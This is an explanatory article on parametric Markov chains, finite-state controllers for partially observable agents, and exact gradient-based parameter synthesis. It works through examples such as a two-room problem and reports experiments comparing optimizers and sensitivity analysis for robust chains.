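# Parametric Markov chains and learned stochastic policies: can gradient-based synthesis tune AI agents?

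## What are parametric Markov chains, randomized controllers and learned stochastic policies?

A parametric Markov chain (pMC) is a model of a system that moves at random from state to state, with unknowns in place of some of its probabilities. These unknowns, called parameters, may stand for unmeasured facts, such as the failure rate of a component, or for choices a designer has yet to make, such as how often a device on a shared network should wait before sending again. Software tools search for parameter values with which the system reaches a goal, avoids a danger or keeps a cost low. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, cite uses of these models in reliability analysis, planning under uncertainty and systems biology.

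Another such choice is the behaviour of an agent that picks its actions at random. A small controller of this kind is little more than a list of probabilities, and a synthesis tool can treat each of them as a parameter. Learned agents also pick actions at random, but on a far larger scale. A neural network computes a probability for every action, and the agent draws its next action from that distribution. The best current tools for pMCs use gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all parameters a little in the direction that improves the result. Neural networks also learn by gradient descent, which raises the question of whether the tools for small controllers could tune learned agents too.

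### Markov chains and what one computes on them

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) uses the example of an algorithm by Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao that imitates a six-sided die with a fair coin. The chain has 13 states, six of which are final, one for each face of the die. Each flip moves the chain along one of two transitions. Some transitions lead back to an earlier state, so there is no limit on how many flips a run can take.

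Two quantities matter most. The reachability probability is the probability that a run ever enters a given set of target states; for each face of the die it is 1/6. The expected reward is the average total of rewards or costs that a run collects until it enters a target state. If each flip adds 1 to the total, the expected total for a throw is 11/3, or about 3.7 flips. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, follow the usual convention that a run which never enters the target has infinite reward, so the expected reward is infinite if there is any chance of missing the target. They also point out that a reachability probability is an expected reward in a chain that gives a reward of 1 on the target state and 0 elsewhere. A method for expected rewards therefore also works for reachability probabilities.

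Neither quantity requires simulation. Write x(s) for the expected reward from state s, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. Then x is 0 on the target, and everywhere else

x(s) = reward(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. With one linear equation per state, a computer can solve the whole system. Model checking is this sort of calculation: it works from the full model rather than from samples, and it determines whether a specification holds, for example that the chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most one in a million.

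### Agents that choose, and agents that cannot see

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. It is stochastic if it gives a probability to each action instead of naming a single one. If the agent's only goal in an MDP is to maximize its chance of reaching a target, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, so the agent needs neither randomness nor memory.

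This changes when the agent cannot see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), each state produces an observation, and several states may produce the same one. The agent must choose its actions using only its observations and past actions.

A small POMDP shows the difference. An agent starts with equal chance in room 1 or room 2, which look the same. The action "left" exits room 1 and "right" exits room 2, and the wrong action leaves the agent where it is. Each attempt takes one step.

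Suppose that the agent has no memory. If it always goes left, it leaves room 1 at once and stays in room 2 for ever. It gets out with probability 1/2, and its expected number of steps is infinite. "Always right" fails in the same way, and there is no other deterministic policy without memory. Now let the agent go left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p at every step. In room 1 each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the agent needs 1/p steps on average; in room 2 it needs 1/(1 − p). Since the two rooms are equally likely at the start, the expected number of steps is

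½ · (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) = 1/(2p(1 − p)).

The agent gets out with certainty for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The expected number of steps is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 2. It rises to about 5.6 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, and to about 50 at p = 0.99.

In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan used a similar problem in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* to prove that a memoryless stochastic policy can be arbitrarily better than every memoryless deterministic one. Their problem also has two states that look alike and two actions, with a payoff of R for the right action and −R for the wrong one. The right action moves the agent to the other state, where the same action is wrong. A deterministic policy therefore earns R at most once and −R at every later step. Choosing by a fair coin flip earns zero on average at every step, so the gap between the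 two policies grows without limit as R increases.

Randomness only partly makes up for what the agent lacks. An agent that could see which room it was in would need one step. An agent with a single bit of memory could alternate between left and right, and would need 1.5 steps on average, one if the first guess is correct and two if not. The ranking is the same in Singh and Jaakkola's problem, where alternating does far better than flipping a coin. Still, randomizing requires little of the agent, and there are other reasons to do it. Heck and colleagues note that designers of distributed protocols randomize to break the symmetry between identical machines, and designers of autonomous systems do it for robustness against noisy sensors.

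### Controllers with finite memory

In general, the best policy for a POMDP may depend on the entire history, so it may need infinite memory, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists. Researchers therefore commonly fix the size of the memory in advance. A finite-state controller (FSC) has a finite number of memory nodes. Given the current node and observation, it draws an action from one probability distribution and its next node from another. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, which Meuleau, Kim and colleagues first presented in 1999, explains that such a controller can remember an event from arbitrarily long ago, but can hold only a limited number of events. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) notes that these controllers also run efficiently once the agent is in operation. A controller with one node, such as the coin with probability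 p, has no memory.

Definitions of finite-state controllers differ. In *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017), the next node may depend on the action just taken. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), it depends only on the old node and the observation. The second definition has fewer free probabilities but rules out some behaviour that the first allows.

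Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain. The POMDP and the controller together form an ordinary Markov chain, the induced Markov chain, whose states are pairs of a POMDP state and a memory node. In the notation of Hudák and colleagues, the probability of moving from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) is

η(n′ | n, z) · Σ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a),

where z is the observation in state s, δ gives the probability of each action a, η that of the next node, and T that of the environment's response; the sum runs over the actions. The chain includes the true state s, which the agent never sees. An analyst who has the model can therefore compute exactly how well the controller does, by solving the linear equations above, and need not reason about what the agent knows or believes. The agent's ignorance enters only through the rule that δ and η depend on z and not on s.

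### Leaving the probabilities open

A pMC is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are expressions in one or more parameters, usually polynomials such as p, 1 − p or 0.6 · p · q. An instantiation assigns a number to every parameter, which turns the pMC into an ordinary Markov chain. One pMC can therefore represent infinitely many Markov chains with the same layout.

Jansen and colleagues turn the die into a pMC by using two coins of unknown bias in different states, with probabilities x and y of heads. The probability of throwing one particular face becomes

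x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

Two fair coins give the correct 1/6, while the instantiation x = 2/5, y = 7/10 gives 1/10. Both x and 1 − x occur because the algorithm uses the same coin at several points, so a larger x helps at one point and hurts at another. Such trade-offs are typical of pMCs and make it difficult to choose good values.

The two-room problem is a pMC with the single parameter p. A start state leads to each room with probability 1/2 and at no cost. Room 1 leads to the exit with probability p and back to itself with probability 1 − p, and in room 2 these probabilities are swapped. The expected cost is 1/(2p(1 − p)), which, like the formula for the die, is a rational function (one polynomial divided by another). *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that for policies without memory, the expected discounted reward,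 in which later rewards count for less, is always a rational function of the policy's action probabilities. The same holds for the undiscounted rewards of a pMC, as long as the parameters stay away from certain edges.

At those edges, a possible transition becomes impossible. An instantiation is graph-preserving if every transition the pMC allows keeps a probability above zero. A region is a set of instantiations, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, and it is graph-preserving if all its members are. For the two rooms, the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 is graph-preserving, but the interval from 0 to 0.9 is not, because room 1 has no way out at p = 0. The probability of getting out is 1 for every p above zero but drops to 1/2 at p = 0, where the expected cost becomes infinite. A gradient-based method cannot handle such a jump, which is why Heck and colleagues confine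 their search to graph-preserving regions.

Considering only graph-preserving instantiations often rules out nothing useful. Junges and colleagues prove that if any instantiation makes the probability of reaching a goal (without first entering a bad state) exceed a given threshold, then some graph-preserving instantiation does so too. This holds because the probability can jump only when additional states lose all access to the goal, and such a jump is always downward. The result does not carry over to keeping a probability low. If the doors of the two rooms led to danger, setting p to 0 or 1 would halve the risk, and no value in between would reduce it. A designer who wants to rule out harm may therefore need to give an action probability zero rather than a small probability.

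The same point applies, in a milder form, to controllers with memory. The agent that alternates between left and right uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so it lies on the boundary of its parameter space. Graph-preserving controllers with two nodes can get arbitrarily close to its 1.5 steps but can't reach that value.

### Finding one good instantiation, or proving that all are good

Suppose that the agent must get out of its room in at most 3 steps on average. Feasibility synthesis is the problem of finding one instantiation that meets such a requirement. Here p = 0.3 works, since the agent then needs about 2.4 steps on average. An ordinary model checker can confirm this on the one Markov chain that p = 0.3 yields, regardless of how the value was found. The search method can guess, follow gradients or restart when it gets stuck, because trust in the result depends only on the final check.

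Verifying a region means determining whether every instantiation in it meets the requirement. All of them do in the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, and none do between 0.8 and 0.9, where even p = 0.8 takes slightly more than 3 steps. The interval from 0.1 to 0.9 contains instantiations of both kinds, so it is inconclusive until it is split. Successful trials cannot prove that a whole region meets the requirement, because it contains infinitely many instantiations. A proof has to bound them all at once. One method, parameter lifting, does this by letting the parameter values vary independently from state to state and bounding the result. Verification is connected to the problem of finding a good instantiation, because showing that a region contains none means verifying that every instantiation in it is bad.

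Junges and colleagues give a practical reason to want the stronger result, a verified region around a controller. Every controller in that region meets the requirement, so a slight change in the original controller's probabilities will not violate it. Gradient descent on its own doesn't guarantee this, because it finds only a single controller.

### From a POMDP to a parametric Markov chain

What makes all this relevant to agents is that the search for a finite-state controller is itself a feasibility problem for a pMC. In the two-room problem the translation was immediate. Junges and colleagues give the general construction for a POMDP and a controller with k memory nodes:

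1. Pair every state of the POMDP with every memory node. The pairs are the states of the pMC.
2. For each combination of observation and node, give every available action but one a parameter for its probability. The last action gets whatever remains, so that the total is 1.
3. For each combination of observation, node and action taken, do the same with the probabilities of the next node.
4. For each transition, multiply the environment's own probability by the probability of the action and by that of the memory update, and add up the products for all actions that can lead there.

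In the worked example, the controller picks action a₁ with probability p, the environment moves from state s₁ to s₂ with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in its first node with probability q₁. The transition's label is the product of these probabilities, 0.6 · p · q₁, which equals 0.15 when p and q₁ are both 0.5.

Steps 2 and 3 attach the parameters to observations rather than states, so states that look alike share parameters. Otherwise, a tool could set the probability of "left" to 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2 and report that the agent needs only one step. An agent couldn't carry out that plan because it can't tell which room it is in. Heck and colleagues call controllers that share parameters in this way "realizable".

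| POMDP with a controller | pMC | Two rooms, no memory |
|---|---|---|
| State and memory node | State | Room |
| Same observation | Same parameters | One p for both rooms |
| Choice of controller | Instantiation | A number for p |

Instantiating the pMC yields exactly the Markov chains that the POMDP induces under controllers with k nodes, and an instantiation meets a specification if and only if its controller does. Junges and colleagues also show how to turn a pMC into a POMDP when every transition carries either a constant or one of the labels p and 1 − p, for some parameter p. The resulting POMDP has as many observations as the pMC has parameters. The two synthesis problems are therefore equally hard, and progress on one also applies to the other.

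Memory makes the model larger. If every observation allows the same number of actions, a controller with k memory nodes has k · (k · actions − 1) parameters for each observation. The two rooms have one observation and two actions, so they need one parameter without memory and six with two memory nodes. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, a satellite has to switch between 36 orbits and avoid collisions with probability 0.995. The model grows from about 6,000 states and a few hundred observations without memory to 288,000 states and thousands of observations with memory of size five, but the satellite's average path becomes about half as long.

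### Neural policies

A neural policy computes its action probabilities instead of storing them in a table. A neural network takes the observation, or the history so far, and uses its weights θ to compute a score h(a) for every action a. The softmax function then gives action a the probability exp(h(a)) divided by the sum of exp(h(b)) over all actions b. For the two rooms, the smallest possible network has a single weight w, the difference between the two scores, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Larger networks may be recurrent, meaning that they carry a memory from step to step. Hudák and colleagues compare recurrent networks with finite-state controllers. Both are state machines that update a memory and draw an action, but a recurrent network's memory is a list of real numbers, with infinitely many possible values. The recurrent network's expected reward is generally intractable to compute in closed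 form, so people estimate it by simulation.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also models language-model agents as policies in MDPs and POMDPs. In *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), the language model is a policy with weights θ that receives the whole interaction history as its state. A run earns a reward of 1 if it solves the task and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the expected reward, which is therefore the probability of success. In Markov chain terms, this is a reachability probability with "task solved" as the target.

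A learned agent formally fits this pattern because any policy induces a Markov chain, though the chain's states may have to be entire histories. The network's weights are the chain's parameters, and a trained network is one instantiation. But each parameter of a finite-state controller is a probability that governs one decision under one observation, whereas a single weight can affect the agent's behaviour in every situation. The exact gradient methods for pMCs also need the full transition matrix in memory, as Gall and colleagues stress, and nobody can write down that matrix for an agent that reads web pages and edits files. Whether gradient-based synthesis is useful for such agents depends on how much of it still works without the matrix and with weights instead of probabilities as parameters.

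## How is the gradient of a parametric Markov chain computed exactly?

The gradient of a pMC is the list of derivatives of its expected reward, one for each parameter. Anyone who has the full model can obtain it by differentiating both sides of the linear equations for the expected reward. Heck and colleagues built their synthesis method on this step. They note that Aberdeen's 2003 doctoral thesis on POMDPs already contains an equivalent system of equations.

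### Differentiating the equations

Collect the expected rewards of all states outside the target in a vector x, their immediate rewards in a vector b, and the transition probabilities between them in a matrix A. The equations then take the form

x = Ax + b.

The entries of A depend on the parameters, so x does too. Pick one parameter p and write ∂ for the derivative with respect to p. By the product rule,

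∂x = (∂A)x + A∂x + ∂b.

If the rewards do not depend on p, the last term is zero. Moving A∂x to the left gives

(I − A)∂x = (∂A)x,

where I is the identity matrix. The original equations, written the same way, are (I − A)x = b. Only the right-hand side differs, so the derivative is itself a kind of expected reward, in which each state pays (∂A)x instead of its usual reward. This payment captures what a slightly larger p does to the very next step. It moves some probability from one successor to another, and x gives the value of each.

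In the two-room problem, the agent goes left with probability p, which is right in room 1 and wrong in room 2. At p = 0.25 the expected numbers of steps are

x₁ = 1 + 0.75 · x₁, so x₁ = 4,

x₂ = 1 + 0.25 · x₂, so x₂ = 4/3.

The probability of staying in room 1 is 1 − p, with derivative −1, and the probability of staying in room 2 is p, with derivative 1. The differentiated equations are therefore

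∂x₁ = −x₁ + 0.75 · ∂x₁, so ∂x₁ = −16,

∂x₂ = x₂ + 0.25 · ∂x₂, so ∂x₂ = 16/9.

The agent starts in either room with probability 1/2, so the derivative of its overall expected number of steps is the average of the two rooms' derivatives, −64/9 or about −7.11. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.26 should therefore reduce the expected number of steps by about 0.07, and it does fall from 2.67 to 2.60.

### Why nobody wants the formula

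For the two rooms, it would have been just as easy to differentiate the closed form, 1/(2p(1 − p)). In larger models, the closed form is hard to compute. Gaussian elimination can find it by removing one unknown at a time from the linear equations, but the coefficients are polynomials instead of numbers. Each step multiplies polynomials together, and the results can become enormous.

Jansen and colleagues give an example with n parameters and n + 2 states. A run has to get past n states in a row, and it gets past the i-th with probability 1 − xᵢ, so the probability of reaching the end is the product of these n factors. Multiplied out, the product has 2ⁿ terms, which is about a million for a model with 22 states. The factored form is short here, but a general-purpose tool is not guaranteed to find such a form for every model. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*,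 prove the same exponential growth for a similar family of models. Their proof showed that earlier work was wrong to claim a polynomial-time method for any number of parameters.

The time needed to compute the formula depends much more on the number of parameters than on the number of states. Hutschenreiter and colleagues show that it takes only polynomial time with a single parameter. In their experiments, the model checker Storm needed less than three minutes for a model with two parameters and about 25,000 equations. But when every transition had its own parameter, Storm's two standard methods failed to finish within 30 minutes on a chain with six states and 42 parameters. A variant of elimination that keeps the intermediate polynomials smaller solved that chain in about four minutes, but timed out on one with seven states.

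Gradient descent needs only the value of the derivative at the current instantiation, not its formula. Heck and colleagues therefore substitute the parameter values before solving the equations. A and ∂A then contain ordinary numbers, and model checkers routinely solve equations of this kind.

The equations for x do not involve ∂x, so the computer solves them first, once. It then inserts the result into the right-hand side (∂A)x and solves a second system for ∂x. The matrix ∂A is different for each parameter, so the second step has to be repeated for every one of them. A pMC with V parameters requires V + 1 linear systems, each with one unknown per state. That is cheap for ten parameters. Of the models that Heck and colleagues tested, the one with the most parameters has 29,749 of them and 61,000 states, so a single full gradient means solving 29,750 systems with 61,000 unknowns each. (Multiplying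 the same matrices in a different order cuts the number of solves to two, however many parameters there are.)

### The derivative as an automaton

Heck and colleagues also give a second description of the derivative, as the expected reward of a machine they call the derived weighted automaton. A weighted automaton resembles a Markov chain, but the numbers on its transitions may be negative or larger than 1. The construction for a parameter p has four steps:

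1. Keep all states of the pMC, with their transitions and rewards.
2. Add a copy ∂s of every state s. The copies have no rewards, and the transitions among them have the same probabilities as those among the originals.
3. Add a transition from each copy ∂s to each original state t, and give it as its weight the derivative of the probability of moving from s to t.
4. Start in the copy of the initial state.

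A run moves among the copies and may then cross to the originals, from which it cannot return. This structure represents the product rule. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, so its derivative is a sum of terms that each differentiate exactly one factor, and the run crosses at the transition whose probability is differentiated.

At p = 0.25, the copy of room 1 has four outgoing transitions: 0.75 back to itself, 0.25 to the copy of the exit, −1 to the original room 1 and +1 to the original exit. The weights still add up to 1 because the probabilities add up to 1 for every p, so their derivatives add up to 0. A run that starts in the copy of room 1 spends 4 steps there on average. Each step contributes −1 times the 4 steps that the agent needs on average to exit from the original room 1, for a total of −16. For room 2, the calculation is 4/3 visits times +1 times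 4/3 steps, or 16/9. The derivative depends on how often the chain visits a state, how p changes the transitions there, and how good or bad the next states are.

Gall and colleagues obtain negative weights in a more general way. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the derivative of its distribution assigns weight +1 to heads and −1 to tails, whatever p is. They define "signed" Markov chains built from such derivatives, and their definition also covers chains with continuous states, which have no finite matrix.

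The automaton expresses a derivative as an expected reward, so methods for expected rewards might apply to it. Heck and colleagues leave open whether parameter lifting is one of those methods. If it is, it could bound a derivative over a whole region, and a derivative that is positive throughout a region proves that raising the parameter there always raises the expected reward. The automaton does not make the calculation faster, because its equations are the original ones stacked into a single system of twice the size. It also cannot be simulated directly, because no random draw has probability −1.

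### Where the derivative exists

The calculation works only if I − A is invertible, which it is if the chain reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. Either all graph-preserving instantiations have this property or none do, so one check is enough for a graph-preserving region.

For room 1 alone, I − A is the number p, and at p = 0 the equation x₁ = 1 + x₁ has no solution. When p is close to 0, the derivative exists but is very large in magnitude. For the average over both rooms, it is about −5,000 at p = 0.01. With reachability probabilities, the problem can be harder to detect. The probability of ever getting out has derivative 0 for all p strictly between 0 and 1, so the gradient doesn't show that this probability drops at p = 0, however close p is to 0.

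*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) calls an instantiation well-defined if every transition probability lies between 0 and 1 and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. Setting p to 0 or 1 in the two-room problem is still well-defined, although it isn't graph-preserving. A model checker can evaluate the resulting chain, but the search can't use a gradient there. Chains without cycles are an exception. They have finitely many paths to the target, so their expected reward is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and Heck and colleagues note that it is differentiable even where some of those probabilities are 0.

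Another way to deal with the edge is to choose parameters that never reach it. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* by computing their finite-state controllers' action probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. They also assume that the goal is reachable from every state of the POMDP. Under these two conditions, the expected reward is differentiable for all values of the controller's parameters.

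Galesloot and colleagues want a controller that does well in the worst of several possible environments. The worst-case reward is a minimum over these environments, so where two of them tie for worst, its derivative may depend on the direction in which the controller's parameters change. Their method picks one of the worst environments and follows its gradient, which is not guaranteed to improve the worst case at every step.

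### Derivatives for models with uncertain probabilities

Worst cases also arise when transition probabilities come from limited data. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) extend the exact derivative to this setting in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*. They aim to find which missing data would help most, rather than to tune a controller.

Their running example is a vehicle that has to deliver a package across five types of terrain, each with an unknown probability of slipping. Estimates from limited trials put the expected travel time at 25.51 steps, while the true figure is 21.62. An engineer who can run more trials has to choose the terrain. The derivative of the expected travel time with respect to the slipping probability is largest for terrain 4, at 22.96, followed by terrain 1, at 16.00. But terrain 4 already has 60 trials and terrain 1 has only 12,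 so another trial on terrain 4 would add little information.

To take this into account, Badings and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that narrows as the number of trials grows. A Markov chain with sets of possible probabilities is called a robust Markov chain, and its value is the expected reward under the worst probabilities in those sets. The parameters are now the numbers of trials on each terrain. The worst-case travel time falls at a rate of 2.74 steps per additional trial on terrain 1, against 0.07 on terrain 4. This reverses the earlier ranking, so the engineer should test terrain 1.

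Computing these derivatives takes an extra stage, because each state of a robust chain contains a small optimization problem, which is to choose the worst probabilities. Badings and colleagues combine all these problems into one linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. They solve it and find the active constraints, which are those that hold with equality at the solution. These form a system of linear equations, so the product rule applies as before. For example, if the agent leaves a single room at each step with a probability between l and u, the worst case is l, which gives an expected 1/l steps. Only the lower bound is active, so the derivative is −1/l² with respect to l and 0 with respect to u.

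The derivative exists if these equations have a unique solution. The solution may not be unique when several choices of probabilities tie for worst, or when more constraints meet at the worst point than are needed to determine it. In the second case, tightening a bound may move the worst point while loosening the same bound does not. Both cases can be detected from the linear program.

The engineer in the example needs to know only which derivative is largest. For such cases, Badings and colleagues give a method that finds the k parameters with the highest derivatives without computing the rest. It gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, requires the weights to add up to k, and maximizes the weighted sum of the derivatives. The sum is largest when the k highest derivatives have weight 1 and all others have weight 0. Because the equations for ∂x are linear, the weighted sum needs only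 one system of equations, which becomes a constraint in a single linear program. The method ranks derivatives by signed value, so finding the most negative ones requires a second program that minimizes the weighted sum.

They timed the methods on grid worlds with up to 1.28 million states, using one desktop computer:

| Type of chain | States | Parameters | Expected reward | All derivatives | Highest derivative |
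|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 921 | 1.9 s | 20 s | 4.5 s |
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 s | 613 s | 49 s |
| Ordinary | 320,000 | 10,000 | 134 s | 12.7 hours* | 448 s |
| Ordinary | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 s | 10.3 hours* | 1,550 s |
| Robust | 5,000 | 921 | 30 s | 25 s | 0.9 s |
| Robust | 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 s | 160 s | 3.5 s |

*Extrapolated from the time for ten derivatives.

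For the largest ordinary chain, computing all derivatives with one solve per parameter would take more than ten hours, while the linear program finds the highest one in 26 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the linear program's advantage because it uses the slow method, with V + 1 solves, as the baseline. In robust chains, computing the expected reward itself is what limits the size of the model. With 80,000 states, Badings and colleagues could not compute it within their one-hour limit, so they could not compute derivatives either. An ordinary chain with 1.28 million states and 10,000 parameters also reached that limit. The derivatives they could compute were accurate, and the highest ones differed by at most about 0.1% from estimates made by changing the parameter slightly and solving again.

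They also tested whether the derivatives help in choosing which parameter to sample next. Starting from 100 trials per parameter, a program repeatedly chose one parameter for further trials, in a grid world with 100 terrains and in a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Choosing by the derivative brought the worst-case bound close to the true value faster than choosing uniformly, choosing the widest interval, or weighting each interval's width by how often the chain visits the relevant states. The experiment assumed that trials can be run for any parameter at will, which is easier for terrains in a simulator than for rare events in the field.

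### What every exact method needs

All these calculations need to hold in memory the matrix A and, for each parameter, the matrix ∂A of local derivatives. Software stores only the nonzero entries. The grid world with 1.28 million states has about 3.8 million transitions, whereas a full table with a cell for every pair of states would have 1.6 trillion cells. But the list of states must be complete, and it grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. An environment with 40 independent on/off switches has about a trillion states.

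The local derivatives are easy to compute once the model is known. For a transition with probability 0.6 · p · q, where p and q belong to the controller and 0.6 to the environment, the derivatives with respect to p and q are 0.6 · q and 0.6 · p. Both contain the environment's factor of 0.6, so computing the exact gradient requires a model of the environment as well as the controller.

Computation time is a limit as well as memory. Gall and colleagues ran a standard exact solver on randomly generated pMCs with 100 parameters, and one gradient took over 200 seconds at about 260,000 states. A search may need hundreds of gradients. One shortcut is to start from x = 0 and ∂x = 0 and apply the equations a fixed number of times, which ignores everything that happens after that many steps. In room 1 at p = 0.25, ten rounds give 3.77 expected steps instead of 4, an error of 6%, and a derivative of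 −12.1 instead of −16, an error of 24%. The derivative's error is larger because long runs contribute more to the derivative than to the expected number of steps. This approximation still needs A and ∂A in full.

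## How well does gradient search find controllers, and what does it guarantee?

With the exact gradient, a search can improve a controller through repeated small changes. Heck and colleagues added such a search to the model checker Storm in 2021. It handled pMCs with thousands of parameters and was often at least ten times faster than earlier methods. A single model-checking run confirms any solution the search finds. If the search fails, a suitable controller may still exist, and the methods that can determine whether one does handle far fewer parameters.

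### The search

The search starts from a pMC, a graph-preserving region and a bound on the expected reward or reachability probability. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the expected reward of the current instantiation. If it meets the bound, stop and return the instantiation.
2. If the search is stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps, jump to a random instantiation in the region.
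3. Compute derivatives and shift the parameters in the direction that improves the expected reward.

The search looks for a controller that is good enough, not the best one. It starts with every parameter a millionth above 0.5, because in some models the derivatives are zero at exactly 0.5 even though that point is not an optimum. It updates 32 parameters at a time, so each update requires solving 33 linear systems instead of one for every parameter in the model. If every parameter in turn has moved by less than a millionth, the search treats the result as a local optimum. Heck and colleagues admit that this test may stop the search too early.

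The simplest update rule, plain gradient descent, multiplies the derivative by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. This can overshoot, as the two-room problem shows. Suppose the agent must get out in at most 3 steps on average, p must stay between 0.1 and 0.9, and the search starts at p = 0.15, where the agent needs 3.9 steps. The derivative there is −21.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 would raise p by 2.15, far beyond the end of the interval. If the search then moves p back to 0.9, the derivative is 49.4 and the next update overshoots the other end, so p keeps jumping between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. A learning rate of 0.001 avoids this and meets the bound after four updates, but a rate that suits one model may be far too small for another.

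Heck and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with several rules that are common in machine learning:

- Momentum adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one, so steps in a constant direction grow longer.
- Nesterov's method does the same but takes the derivative at the point where the momentum is about to carry the parameter, which helps it to slow down before an optimum.
- RMSProp gives each parameter its own learning rate, which is smaller for parameters whose recent derivatives were large.
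- Adam also averages the recent derivatives themselves, and RAdam corrects for the erratic learning rates of Adam's first few steps.
- The sign-only variants of plain gradient descent, momentum and Nesterov's method ignore the size of the derivative and use only its sign.

In the two-room problem, the plain sign-only rule with a learning rate of 0.1 moves p from 0.15 to 0.25. The agent then needs 2.7 steps, so the search ends after one update. The sign is also easier to compute than the derivative. Cutting off the calculation for room 1 after ten rounds gave −12.1 instead of −16, but both are negative, so the sign-only step is the same.

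All these rules can move a parameter out of its region, and Heck and colleagues tested three remedies. Projection sets the parameter back to the nearest bound and clears its momentum. A barrier function adds a term to the objective that heavily penalizes values close to the bounds. The logistic method replaces each parameter with an unrestricted number, which an S-shaped function maps into the allowed interval. The one-weight network for the two rooms turns w into p in the same way. Heck and colleagues ruled out a fourth method, which penalizes a parameter only after it has left the region, because the chain might then no longer be graph-preserving.

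### The experiments

The test models came from POMDPs and two Bayesian networks, which are models of how random variables depend on each other. Heck and colleagues left out the usual pMC examples with only two or four parameters. Each search ran on a single processor thread for at most two hours. The table lists some of the models, and the last column shows the number of parameters whose best value lay at a bound of the region.

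| Model | Specification concerns | States | Parameters | Best value at a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child (Bayesian network) | Probability | 243 | 223 | 170 |
| hailfinder (Bayesian network) | Probability | 1,540 | 1,249 | 0 |
| nrp (communication protocol) | Probability | 5,806 | 704 | 340 |
| refuel | Probability | 7,507 | 794 | 570 |
| samplerocks | Expected cost | 11,278 | 2,844 | 644 |
| maze2, medium | Expected cost | 5,340 | 2,624 | 1,257 |
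| maze2, large | Expected cost | 61,000 | 29,749 | Unknown |

The two competing methods were particle swarm optimization and quadratically constrained quadratic programming (QCQP). Particle swarm optimization moves a swarm of candidate instantiations through the region and draws each towards the best points found so far. It model-checks every candidate, which shows how good the candidate is but not in which direction to improve it. QCQP treats the expected rewards as unknowns alongside the parameters, so the equation for room 1, x₁ = 1 + (1 − p) · x₁, contains a product of two unknowns. Such products make the problem non-convex, so a solver may get stuck at a local optimum. QCQP therefore solves a convex approximation around the current guess and repeats the process from the new point.

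Momentum with signs only, combined with projection, did best overall. It beat particle swarm optimization on every model, both with bounds close to the best known value and with bounds relaxed by 20%. It was often at least ten times faster than QCQP, but QCQP was faster on samplerocks. On the large maze, every gradient run timed out.

The choice of bounds somewhat favours gradient descent. Where the literature gave no optimum, Heck and colleagues ran gradient descent several times and used the best value it found as the optimum. On those models, the other methods had to match a value that gradient descent was known to reach. The ranking hardly changed with the relaxed bounds, which reduce this advantage.

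The failure on the large maze is probably due more to the implementation than to gradient search itself. With 32 parameters per update, one pass over all 29,749 parameters requires solving about 30,700 linear systems. Even at four systems per second, this would take more than two hours. Multiplying the matrices in the other order would give the entire gradient by solving only two systems, but the search would then update all parameters at once.

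### Why signs and hard walls work well

In many of these models, a large share of the parameters have their best value at a bound. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. If a parameter p occurs in only one state, as p on one transition and 1 − p on another, then the expected reward has the form

(a + b · p) / (c + d · p),

where a, b, c and d do not depend on p. The derivative of this expression is (bc − ad)/(c + dp)², which has the same sign for every p. The expected reward therefore rises throughout the interval or falls throughout it (or is constant), and one of the two ends is optimal. In room 1 alone, the expected number of steps is 1/p, so the agent should make p as large as possible. The optimum moves to the middle only because room 2 looks the same and requires the opposite action. A parameter can have its best value strictly inside its interval only if several states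 share it and pull it in different directions.

When the optimum is at the end of a parameter's range, the search needs only the sign of the derivative, and the size can be misleading. Suppose a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and has little influence on the result, with a derivative of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves it by 0.0001 per update and needs about 5,000 updates to get from the middle of the range to the end. If momentum uses only the sign of the derivative, the steps are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the parameter reaches the end on the third update. Heck and colleagues give a second reason why using signs works well. If a parameter with a large influence on the result takes a full step in the first batch, the search may meet the required bound on the result before it has updated most of the other parameters.

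RMSProp and Adam also adjust for the size of the derivative, but they were typically slower. Heck and colleagues say this is because the parameters in these models occur with almost the same frequency, so giving each one its own learning rate helps little.

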